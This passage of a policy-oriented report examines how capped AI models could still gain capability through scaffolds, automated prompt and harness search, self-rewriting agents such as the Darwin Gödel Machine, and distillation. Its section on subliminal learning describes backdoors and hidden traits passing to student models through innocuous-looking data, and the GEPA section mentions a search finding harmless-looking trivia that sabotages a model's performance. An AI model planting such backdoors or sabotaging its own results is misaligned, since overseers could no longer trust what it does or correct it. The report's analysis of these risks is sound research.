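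The scoring rule exaggerates the difference. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the human's move count by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25%. An agent that forgets what it has learned and explores again can therefore lose most of its score even if it completes the level.

A training cap imposed the day after Astra's release would also have left little of the 36-point gain to discover later, because customers could use retained reasoning and compaction from the start. OpenAI trains its models to work with both features and uses them in its own products. The comparison does show that a test can badly underestimate a model when the scaffold discards information the model needs.

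Some claims about scaffolds rest on weaker comparisons. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a near-perfect result for Claude Opus 5 with a scaffold based on Fox and colleagues' method, and compares it with the model's official 30.16%. But the company tested on the 25 public games, while the official score comes from unpublished ones. According to ARC Prize, one prize-winner in its ARC-AGI-3 competition warned that results on the public games did not reliably predict the leaderboard. It is therefore unclear how much of the 70-point difference is due to the scaffold.

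### Combining models: Land's system

Memory matters less in ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's previous benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has two guesses to infer the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Land built a scaffold around three models that were commercially available at the end of 2025, without training any of them.

His system produces up to 29 answers to a puzzle, 21 of them from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts receive the puzzle as text and others as a picture, and some must write a program that transforms the grid. If the early attempts agree, the system skips the rest. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then each read all the reasoning together and pick the two answers they rate best, and the system submits the two with the most points.

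On ARC Prize's unpublished puzzles, the system scored 72.9% at $38.99 per task. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90 and Opus 4.5 alone scored 37.6% at $2.40, so the scaffold scored 20 points higher than GPT-5.2 at about 20 times the cost. Land also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0% as a standalone model, but that leaderboard entry used a scaffold made by another company, Poetiq.

Most of the gain seems to come from making many varied attempts. At least one attempt was right for 144 of the 167 test grids in the public puzzles, and the system as a whole solved 128. A majority vote over the same attempts would have solved 120. The judges also picked out seven correct minority answers and put together one correct answer that no single attempt had reached. Variety mattered because the methods failed on different puzzles. Among the 130 grids for which the system made all 29 attempts, seven were solved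 only by programs, six only by picture-based attempts and two only by text-based attempts.

This breakdown comes from a single run, and Land did not rerun the system with parts removed. He also tuned it on the public puzzles, although it scored only three points lower on the unpublished ones. The official test had tool use switched off.

### Scaffolds that add little or do harm

More elaborate scaffolds often bring no further improvement. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In ReAct, one of METR's scaffolds, the model takes an action, checks the result and repeats. In the other, Triframe, an adviser suggests a strategy before each action. Several copies of the model then propose actions, other copies rate them,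 and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one.

METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often each commercial agent did better. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget hardly changed its result.

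The commercial agents had picked up habits from working with people. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck to its plan and submitted a solution it had recognised as poor. METR thinks better prompts might fix some of this and bring a moderate improvement. METR found that one competent scaffold did about as well as another, which does not show that a model would do as well without one.

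Fox and colleagues found something similar on ARC-AGI-3. A rival scaffold called WorldModeler gives GPT-5.5 about 600 lines of instructions, helper programs and two assistant agents. It scored 45.1% in a single run, while Fox and colleagues' simple log averaged 41.2%. WorldModeler used nearly six times as many tokens.

Adding agents can make results much worse. Kim and colleagues tested nine models on six kinds of task, first with one agent and then with four ways of organising a team. They kept the tools, prompts and computing budget the same. Across all the tasks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but the average hides enormous differences:

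| Task | Single agent | Team results |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | up to 63.1% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% to 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% |

A financial question splits easily into parts. One agent can read the company's filings while another follows the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. In the Minecraft task, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the object in three turns, while the team used much of its budget on messages. In the worst team, the agents worked separately and the software joined their outputs without comparing them, whereas in the repeated attempts described in the previous section, a vote or a checker picks one answer.

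Kim and colleagues also suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their results include exceptions in both directions. On financial analysis, OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% as single agents and 79% with a coordinator. On command-line tasks, single agents scored 34.4%, and adding a coordinator lowered that to 27.8%. Their full statistical model explains a little over a third of the variation, and two of the six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per test. How well a task divides into parts seems a better guide to whether extra agents will help than the 45% threshold.

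### Do newer models need less scaffolding?

Many engineers expect each new model to make part of their scaffold unnecessary. For any fixed task, they seem to be right. If a new model gets 99.9% of steps right, it completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, and a check that catches half its errors adds only 5 points, compared with 24 before. But people will give the better model longer tasks. On a 1,000-step task, its chance of success is back at 37%, and the check again raises it to 61%.

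There is some evidence that newer models benefit less from elaborate scaffolds. Land reports that models released after he submitted his system soon narrowed the gap with it at a fraction of the cost. One prize-winning entry in ARC Prize's competition got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

Better memory, by contrast, still helps newer models. Fox and colleagues' log added at least 15.7 points for each of the three models they tested, and Astra, which is newer still, gained 36 points from better memory at maximum effort. On NetHack, the log roughly doubled the best scores of both GPT-5.6 and the weaker Kimi K3. A more capable model can do without advice on how to reason, but it cannot infer a board that has dropped out of its context or a fact that nobody knew when its training ended. Newer models therefore seem to need less instruction and fewer supervising agents,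 but still benefit from good tools and records.

A simple loop with a command line and a good log would probably give a model frozen today much of the available gain immediately, because developers have already trained current models to use tools. Later gains would have to come mostly from better search engines, simulators and testing programs, and from the agent's accumulating records. A cap would also make this work more worthwhile, because there might be no next model to make it unnecessary. At present, a team may spend a year on a scaffold and then find that the next model does as well without it.

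Some failures would remain. For 23 of Land's 167 test grids, none of the attempts was right, and the judges could produce a correct answer for only one of those. Fox and colleagues suggest that further work could train models to suit a new scaffold, but the holder of a capped model could not do this. If the model has an unhelpful habit, such as stopping to consult an absent user, engineers can only try to work around it with prompts and software.

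## Automated search for better prompts and scaffolds

Engineers improve a scaffold by running the agent, reading the logs of its failures and changing the prompt or the code. A language model can do these steps too, so a frozen model can help improve its own scaffold.

### The search loop

*HGM-Dual* (2026) states the problem formally. Let H be the scaffold, or harness, let H(x) be what the frozen model produces on task x with it, and let J be the score of the result. The search looks for the harness with the highest average score over the tasks of interest:

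H* = arg max over H of E[J(x, H(x))]

No formula predicts how a new sentence in a prompt will change the score, so a program has to search by trial and error:

1. Start a pool with one simple prompt or agent program, and score it on a set of tasks.
2. Pick a candidate from the pool, run it on a few tasks and record everything, including error messages.
3. Give a model the candidate and the record, and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a changed version.
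4. Run the new version on the same tasks, and discard it if it does no better.
5. Otherwise, score it on a larger set of tasks and add it to the pool.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the best score.

The loop changes only text and code, not the weights.

### Evolving prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly these steps to improve prompts. One of its test systems answers questions by searching for documents twice. GEPA expanded the original one-line prompt for the second search into about a page of instructions, including advice to look for what the first search missed instead of rephrasing the question.

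GEPA chooses which prompt to develop next by picking at random among the candidates that have the top score on at least one task, so a prompt with one unusual strength can survive. With the small open model Qwen3 8B, this raised the average score over four benchmarks by 12.4 percentage points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always developed the candidate with the best average.

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates the weights. With 24,000 rollouts (scored runs of the system on a single task) per benchmark, GRPO raised Qwen3 8B's average over six benchmarks from 45.2% to 48.9%. GEPA reached 54.9% with about 3,900 rollouts. It needs fewer because a model can learn from the written record of a failed run, while GRPO learns only from the score. GRPO did better on competition mathematics, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

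More reinforcement learning might have reversed the overall result, since other projects use hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The main GRPO runs also trained only an adapter, though full fine-tuning gave a similar result on the one benchmark where the researchers tried it. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average score from 53.0% to 65.2%, and the searches for all six benchmarks together cost only $86.

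### Playbooks that accumulate

*Agentic Context Engineering*, or ACE (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), builds a long playbook instead of a polished prompt. One copy of the model attempts a task, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third writes them as short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the playbook, removes duplicates and counts how often each entry helped or misled the model.

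The entries stay separate because a model that rewrites all the notes at once can lose most of their content. In one run of an earlier method, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without notes.

On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate everyday apps by writing code, ACE raised the open model DeepSeek-V3.1's score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. ACE used 357 rollouts and took under three hours, compared with 1,434 rollouts and 15 hours for GEPA. ACE can also keep adding entries while the agent is in use, like the game log in the previous section.

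*Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), a successor to ACE, also lets a model revise the method for building the playbook. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

### Agents that rewrite agents

A search over code can change an agent's tools and workflow as well as its instructions. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had GPT-4 write whole agent programs, which the weaker GPT-3.5 then ran. They gave GPT-4 an archive of all earlier designs and their scores. Each search produced 25 to 30 new designs and cost $300 to $500. The best design scored 53.4% on a set of multilingual mathematics problems, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On graduate-level science questions the difference was only three points, probably because GPT-3.5 lacked the necessary knowledge.

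*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) goes further, because the agent rewrites its own code. The search started with a bare coding agent with a command line and a simple file editor, running on a frozen Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each of 80 rounds, the program picked a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent read the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. Any new version that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent, because later versions might build on it.

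After 80 rounds, the best agent fixed 50% of the software bugs in a subset of SWE-bench, up from 20%. It could view and edit parts of files, try several fixes for a bug and have a model choose among them. Human engineers already knew these techniques, and the best open-source agent did about as well. A search that started from a good modern scaffold would therefore probably gain much less than 30 percentage points.

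The researchers also ran a version of the experiment in which the original bare agent made all the changes. Its gains soon tapered off, so the better scaffolds in the main experiment had made the same frozen model better at improving scaffolds.

Newer systems automate more of the process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people fixed the rules for choosing and keeping agents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a successor, Hyperagents, that can edit its own procedure for making modifications. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a fixed model carries out tasks, software groups its failures into recurring patterns, and the same model then proposes changes to its harness. *Meta-Harness* (2026) gives a coding agent the full logs and scores of all earlier candidates, whereas several earlier methods used at most 30,000 tokens of feedback per step. The harness it found ranked first among agents using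 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on a benchmark of command-line tasks.

### Searching for the answer itself

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the same loop to search for solutions to a problem rather than for a better agent. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs that each encode a possible solution. A model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Researchers have used it to prove new limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate certain hard problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

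*CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same kind that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. The program such a system produces solves one problem and can run without the model that wrote it, so there is little reason to expect it to help with unrelated tasks.

### Whether the gains carry over

A prompt or agent found by search might work only with the model and benchmark used in that search. Three of the groups tested this by trying theirs on other models or benchmarks. The last two columns compare the transferred prompt or agent with the starting system, except for Hu and colleagues' agents, which are compared with the best hand-designed agent.

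| What the search found | Where it was tried | Comparison | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini, same benchmarks | 53.0% | 62.0% |
| Hu and colleagues' puzzle agents for GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet, same puzzles | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' mathematics agents | Other mathematics problems | 43.6% | 69.5% |
| Hu and colleagues' mathematics agents | Science questions | 31.6% | 29.9% |
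| Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent | o3-mini, SWE-bench | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench agent | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Prompts and scaffolds developed with one model also worked well with others. Prompts that GEPA optimized for another model gave GPT-4.1 Mini about three quarters of the gain it got from prompts optimized for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 40 points from an agent scaffold evolved with its predecessor. The holder of a capped model can therefore use scaffolds that other people developed with other models, including newer ones.

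Transfer between tasks was less reliable. Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages, and most of the exercises require changes to only one file. The agent evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as one evolved on Polyglot, but the Polyglot agent gained little on SWE-bench, where a bug may involve several files. Evolving on the harder benchmark probably produced more general tools.

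The evidence that playbooks transfer between models is weaker. ACE also improved GPT-5.1 and two open models, but the method was run afresh on each one instead of reusing an existing playbook. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* reports that its contexts lose 4–7% less performance than other methods' contexts when moved from a strong model to a weak one, so they still lose some.

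### What limits the search

The search needs a score, and it improves whatever the score measures. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found harmless-looking trivia that cut GPT-5 Mini's result on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. Writing a good score can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. ACE did nearly as well on AppWorld without the correct answers as with them, because the agent got feedback on whether its code ran. On a financial labelling task with no such feedback, learning during use lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3%.

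Overfitting is another problem, because the best score in a large pool of candidates is partly luck. Suppose 80 candidates all have a true success rate of 20%, and a program tests each on 50 tasks. On average, the best will score about 35%. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared. One variant of GEPA lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9% to 28.2% on an instruction-following test that contained kinds of instruction missing from the search data. Overfitting does no harm if the user only wants to solve the tasks used in the search, as with AlphaEvolve.

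Guarding against it takes more testing, which is already the most resource-intensive part of the search. GEPA used most of its rollouts to score candidates, and Hu and colleagues spent most of their money on scoring too. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, even though it tested weak candidates on only a few tasks.

The quality of the proposals matters even more than their number. When *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) replaced a strong Gemini model with a cheaper one as the proposer, the same budget paid for more rounds, but the final harnesses were worse because the cheaper model misdiagnosed failures. Under a cap, whoever holds the models could use the strongest existing one to improve a weaker one's scaffold, as Hu and colleagues did with GPT-4. Proposals for the strongest model's own scaffold would have to come from that model or from human engineers.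 An improved scaffold might help the model make better proposals for a while, but nobody has shown that this continues indefinitely with fixed weights.

### Does the search count as training?

The mathematics supports calling automated prompt search a form of training. Agrawal and colleagues define an AI system's learnable parameters as its prompts and weights together, and write a single objective for both. GEPA adjusts the prompts and GRPO adjusts the weights, each by trial and feedback on a training set. Sengupta and Wang (2026), in *HARBOR*, likewise argue that harness design is a machine-learning problem. Weight training and harness search can also complement each other, as in *WHALE* (2026), which alternates between them. A developer no longer allowed to train weights could continue searching for better harnesses. If a cap is meant to stop a system from becoming more capable, it hardly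 matters whether the improvement is in its weights or its instructions.

On the other hand, defining training by trial and feedback would cover an engineer who reads a few failures and rewrites a prompt. It would also count an assistant's ongoing notes on its work as a continuous training run. A drafter could restrict the definition to automated searches above some number of trials, but a developer could get around that by dividing a search into smaller ones or having a person approve each change. The playbook a search produces is also easier to correct than new weights, because people can read it and delete an entry, while a single lesson is hard to find and remove from a model's weights.

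Counting the search's computation as training would make little difference under a compute threshold. If GEPA's 3,900 rollouts took 10,000 tokens each on the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section, the search would use about 5.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 1/180,000 of the original training run. The definition of training matters mainly for a permit that forbids all further training, however small.

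The narrow definition seems better for such a permit because an inspector can check whether weights have changed, and because the broad definition would also cover ordinary software work.

The narrow definition still needs care when a system contains more than one model. *Turbo Harness* (2026) keeps the main model frozen but uses reinforcement learning to train a small second model, which adapts the harness to each task. This is training under any definition, but a permit that only required the main model's weights to stay frozen would allow it.

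## Distillation: training new models on a capped model's outputs

A better prompt or scaffold helps only while the frozen model is running. Distillation instead trains another model, the student, on the frozen model's output, so only the rules on training the student can limit distillation.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to replace a group of large neural networks, too slow to serve to many users, with a single small one. They trained the small network to reproduce the probability that the large networks gave to every possible answer, rather than training it only on the right answers. The probabilities of the wrong answers help the small network learn which things look alike. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of showing a garbage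 truck, but a far smaller chance of showing a carrot.

Very small probabilities hardly affect training, so Hinton and colleagues evened them out with a "temperature" T. A network computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If three answers have scores of 10, 5 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5 they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student model can learn much more from the second and third answers.

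Training then reduces the following loss, or measure of error:

loss = −λ T² Σ_i p_i log q_i − (1 − λ) log r

Here p and q are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and r is the probability the student gives to the correct answer at temperature 1. The first term measures how badly the student matches the teacher, the second measures how badly it predicts the correct answer, and λ sets the balance between them. The factor T² offsets the effect of a higher temperature, which shrinks the first term's influence on the student's weights by about that factor.

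On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's outputs. In another run, the researchers removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering 3, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's outputs, which gave images of other digits a small probability of being a 3.

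In a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and every position in a text is a separate example. In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position, so the training corrects the student's own mistakes. Both versions work best if teacher and student split text into the same tokens. Both also require the teacher's probabilities, which anyone with the teacher's weights can compute but customers of an online service usually cannot see.

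### Training on the teacher's text

The other form of distillation needs only the teacher's answers. A developer collects these and fine-tunes the student on them as if people had written them. In the formula above, this method keeps only the second term and treats each token the teacher wrote as the correct one. Anyone who can buy the teacher's answers can do this, which is why AI companies and their competitors argue over it.

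The most useful text to collect is the teacher's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, includes a training example in which the task is to find the only whole number n for which a certain minimum is also a whole number. A student trained on only the question and the answer, 12, could reduce its loss by memorising "12". To work the answer out, it would have to fit the whole derivation into very little computation. The full trace reduces the problem to n⁴ + 289 = m², factorises 289, finds n = 12 and m = 145, and checks the result. Each step is small enough for the student to predict from the preceding text, and most of the steps are useful in other problems.

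### From 800,000 examples to 1,000

To make training data, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several answers to each problem and kept only the correct and readable ones. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples on writing, factual questions and other subjects, some of them from an earlier model's training data. It then fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Llama families on the whole set, without reinforcement learning.

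| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

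DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning alone to teach the same 32-billion-parameter base model to reason. After more than 10,000 training steps, the model scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. DeepSeek concluded that small models gain more from learning from a stronger model than from reinforcement learning alone, which also takes enormous computation at this scale. Creating the fine-tuning data took only 5,000 of the 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reports for R1.

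Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how few examples distillation needs. They gathered 59,029 questions, had a Google Gemini reasoning model answer them, and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its score from 8 to 15 of the 30 AIME problems. The fine-tuned model solved 17 when software made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop. Giving the original model extra inference compute, through a majority vote over 64 attempts, did not bring it up to the fine-tuned model's score.

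Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave much worse results. Only 53.6% of the selected solutions were correct. The researchers kept the wrong ones to teach the process of reasoning, and the result suggests that the student learned mainly from that.

A thousand examples cannot contain much mathematics. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, takes the result to mean that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained weights. If so, the traces mostly taught the student to use what it already knew. That would explain why the method works so quickly, and it would also mean that the method does little for a poorly pre-trained student.

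Small students have continued to improve. *Collaborative Reasoning Distillation via Cross-Feedback and Coherent Curation* (2026) combines the reasoning of more than one teacher. Its 4-billion-parameter student scores 97.3% on a set of 500 MATH problems, the same as R1, and beats R1's 32-billion-parameter student on every mathematics and programming test in the comparison. Part of this improvement may come from better base models. The method adds less to a model that already reasons well. It raised one such model, with 30 billion parameters, from 70.9% to 73.2% on the 2025 AIME.

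### What a student costs to train

DeepSeek's 804,745 examples average 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The formulas from the first section then give:

| Step | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| R1 writes the examples | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10²⁰ |
| A 32-billion-parameter student trains on them once | 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |
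| The same student trains on them three times | 3 × the line above | 2.5 × 10²¹ |

DeepSeek trained its student models for two to three passes over the examples, so writing the examples and training one student took at most about 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about 1/360 of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Miotti's draft treaty prohibits a model. This total leaves out the answers that DeepSeek threw away. If R1 had written ten answers for every one DeepSeek kept, the writing would have taken 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

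The s1 run was far smaller. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 chips for 26 minutes. Each chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, so the run used at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A permit that allowed a small amount of fine-tuning for routine repairs would probably allow this run too.

These figures leave out the student's own pre-training, which uses the most compute. Pre-training a 32-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly 800 times as much as three passes over DeepSeek's examples. Distillation therefore takes little compute only if the developer already has a good base model. Under a cap, that would mostly mean an open model from before the cap, if the rules allowed further training of it, or a new model small enough to stay below the threshold.

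### When distillation beats ordinary training

A developer could also use a teacher from the start and pre-train the student on its probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, a study by Apple, measured when this pays. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. With N for parameters, D for training tokens, and S and T for student and teacher, the total compute is roughly:

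compute ≈ 6 N_S D_S + 2 N_T D_S + 6 N_T D_T

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it over the student's training text, and train the student. If the developer has to do all three and wants only one student, ordinary training gives a better model for the same compute. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, its training doesn't count toward the total, and distillation can give the better model. This advantage lasts only up to a certain amount of student training, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that point, ordinary training catches up and can overtake distillation.

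A cap would make both conditions more common. The capped models would already exist, so nobody would need to train a new teacher, and a limit on the compute in each new run would keep more students in the range where a teacher helps. It is uncertain how much this would matter at today's scale, because the experiments used fairly small models and measured how well they predicted ordinary English text, not how well they reasoned.

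The same study found that a better teacher can produce a worse student. As the teacher improves, its predictions become harder for a weak student to match, and at some point this hurts the student more than the teacher's greater accuracy helps. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. It depends on how well each model can learn, not only on its size.

### What the student fails to learn

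A teacher cannot supply correct solutions to problems it never solves, so its own level is roughly the limit for a student. DeepSeek kept only correct reasoning when filtering its training data, so the hardest problems dropped out. In the scaling law of Busbridge and colleagues, a student with unlimited size and data ends up with the same error as its teacher, though some of their real students did slightly better. A student can go further by combining the strengths of several teachers or by learning from solutions that one teacher found through extra inference.

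Small students can also store fewer facts. R1's 7-billion-parameter student scored six times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics, but about the same on the science questions, which require more knowledge. The smallest student scored three times as high as GPT-4o in mathematics but far lower in science, where its 33.8% was not much better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

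Choosing a teacher for a student model remains difficult. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) cites evidence that small models can struggle with the reasoning of much stronger ones, even when every step is correct. It proposes giving the student the first part of a teacher's solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest. If it rarely can, the solution probably suits a larger student better. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) notes that students of reasoning models also inherit a tendency to overthink simple tasks.

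Distillation may not transfer a scaffold's gains into a student's weights. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) used a scaffold that splits a problem into branches and calls the model between 3 and 85 times. The researchers then trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on the results. More calls nearly always improved the scaffolded teacher, but the student's performance showed no clear trend. Neither more examples nor longer training brought the student up to the teacher's level.

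Finally, a student may copy the teacher's style without the skill behind it. Training rewards the student for predicting each token, and many tokens in a reasoning trace belong to phrases such as "wait, let me check that". A weak student can learn to write the phrase and still miss the mistake. Tests with one checkable answer reveal this, because a fluent derivation of the wrong number scores nothing. R1's students did well on such tests, so they had clearly learned more than style in mathematics and programming. Style and skill are harder to separate in an essay or a business plan, where a confident tone can impress the person grading it. A fair test also needs a suitable baseline, so *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares R1's students with related models already trained to follow instructions. Otherwise, better conversation could be mistaken for better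 reasoning.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Student models can also acquire traits that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a strong preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and trained a student on what was left. The student came to prefer the same animal, an effect the researchers named subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect occurred as long as the teacher and student shared a base model.

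The usual explanation for this condition starts with two identical copies of a model. Fine-tuning one copy to prefer owls, for example, shifts its weights, which slightly changes everything it writes, including numbers. When the other copy trains on those numbers, its weights move in a similar direction, so it acquires the preference too. In a model with different starting weights, the same numbers need not correspond to the same preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues on similar grounds that shared starting weights are required.

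More recent experiments suggest that they make the effect much stronger but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on number sequences and compared them with control students whose teachers had no animal preference. A run counted as a success if the student assigned a higher probability to its teacher's preferred animal than any of the controls did.

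| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same design, different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The success rates in the lower rows are still well above chance. But these were small models, most with only 160 million parameters, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as brittle in later studies. It is unclear how strong the effect would be in a large commercial model.

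R1's students were at low risk of this because they started from Qwen and Llama models, not DeepSeek's own. The risk is greater when a company distils a model into another version built on the same base. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* notes that backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, can also pass to a student this way. An inspector might then read all the training data and find nothing wrong. The paper also reports detecting the acquired traits from changes in the student's weights, without seeing the data, so inspecting weights may be more useful than inspecting data.

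### More models, not a stronger one

Distillation from a single capped model will probably not raise the frontier much, if at all. It would mainly give many other models most of that model's ability. R1's 32-billion-parameter student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters, so it needs far less memory and runs on much cheaper equipment. It does almost as much arithmetic per token as R1, which uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, but the 7-billion-parameter student does only about a fifth as much as R1.

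A smaller student also needs less computation per attempt, which makes repeated attempts more practical. With a majority vote over 64 attempts, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single attempt. If the answers were equally long, the vote took about 12 times as much computation as R1's single answer. Someone without enough memory to run R1 could therefore beat its single-attempt score on these problems by waiting longer, although R1 reached 86.7% with the same kind of vote.

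The spread would continue for as long as the teacher stayed available. Methods for choosing examples would improve, and developers could train new students on better data each year. If a capped model later turned out to be dangerous, its operator could withdraw it or monitor its use more closely. Neither measure would affect students whose weights were already on other people's computers.

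## Training the results of extra inference back into the weights

A student model rarely gets much better than its teacher, but a model with a good scaffold, or with a hundred attempts at each problem, is a better teacher than the same model answering once. A developer can give a model this help, keep the answers that a checker accepts and train the same model on them. If the training works, the new model does in one attempt what the old one could do only with help. The developer can then repeat the process with the new model. This loop could raise the frontier, whereas distillation from one capped model mostly spreads existing ability. Each round changes the weights, so how far a cap restricts the loop depends on which computation the cap counts.

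### Learning from search in board games

The best-known success is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program from *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its neural network takes a board position and produces move suggestions and an estimate of who will win. Ord describes its training as two alternating steps. In the first, amplification, a search program runs the network thousands of times to look ahead before each move, and plays 25,000 games against itself. In the second, distillation, training brings the network's initial suggestions closer to the moves the search favored, and its win estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network then guides the next round of search.

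After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could not match the search's choices any more closely, and progress stopped. With search, the final program had an estimated rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games in eleven. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol was rated 3,739. Without any search, the new network was rated 3,055, so the loop had put roughly the skill of a human professional into the weights. Search during the game added more than 2,000 points.

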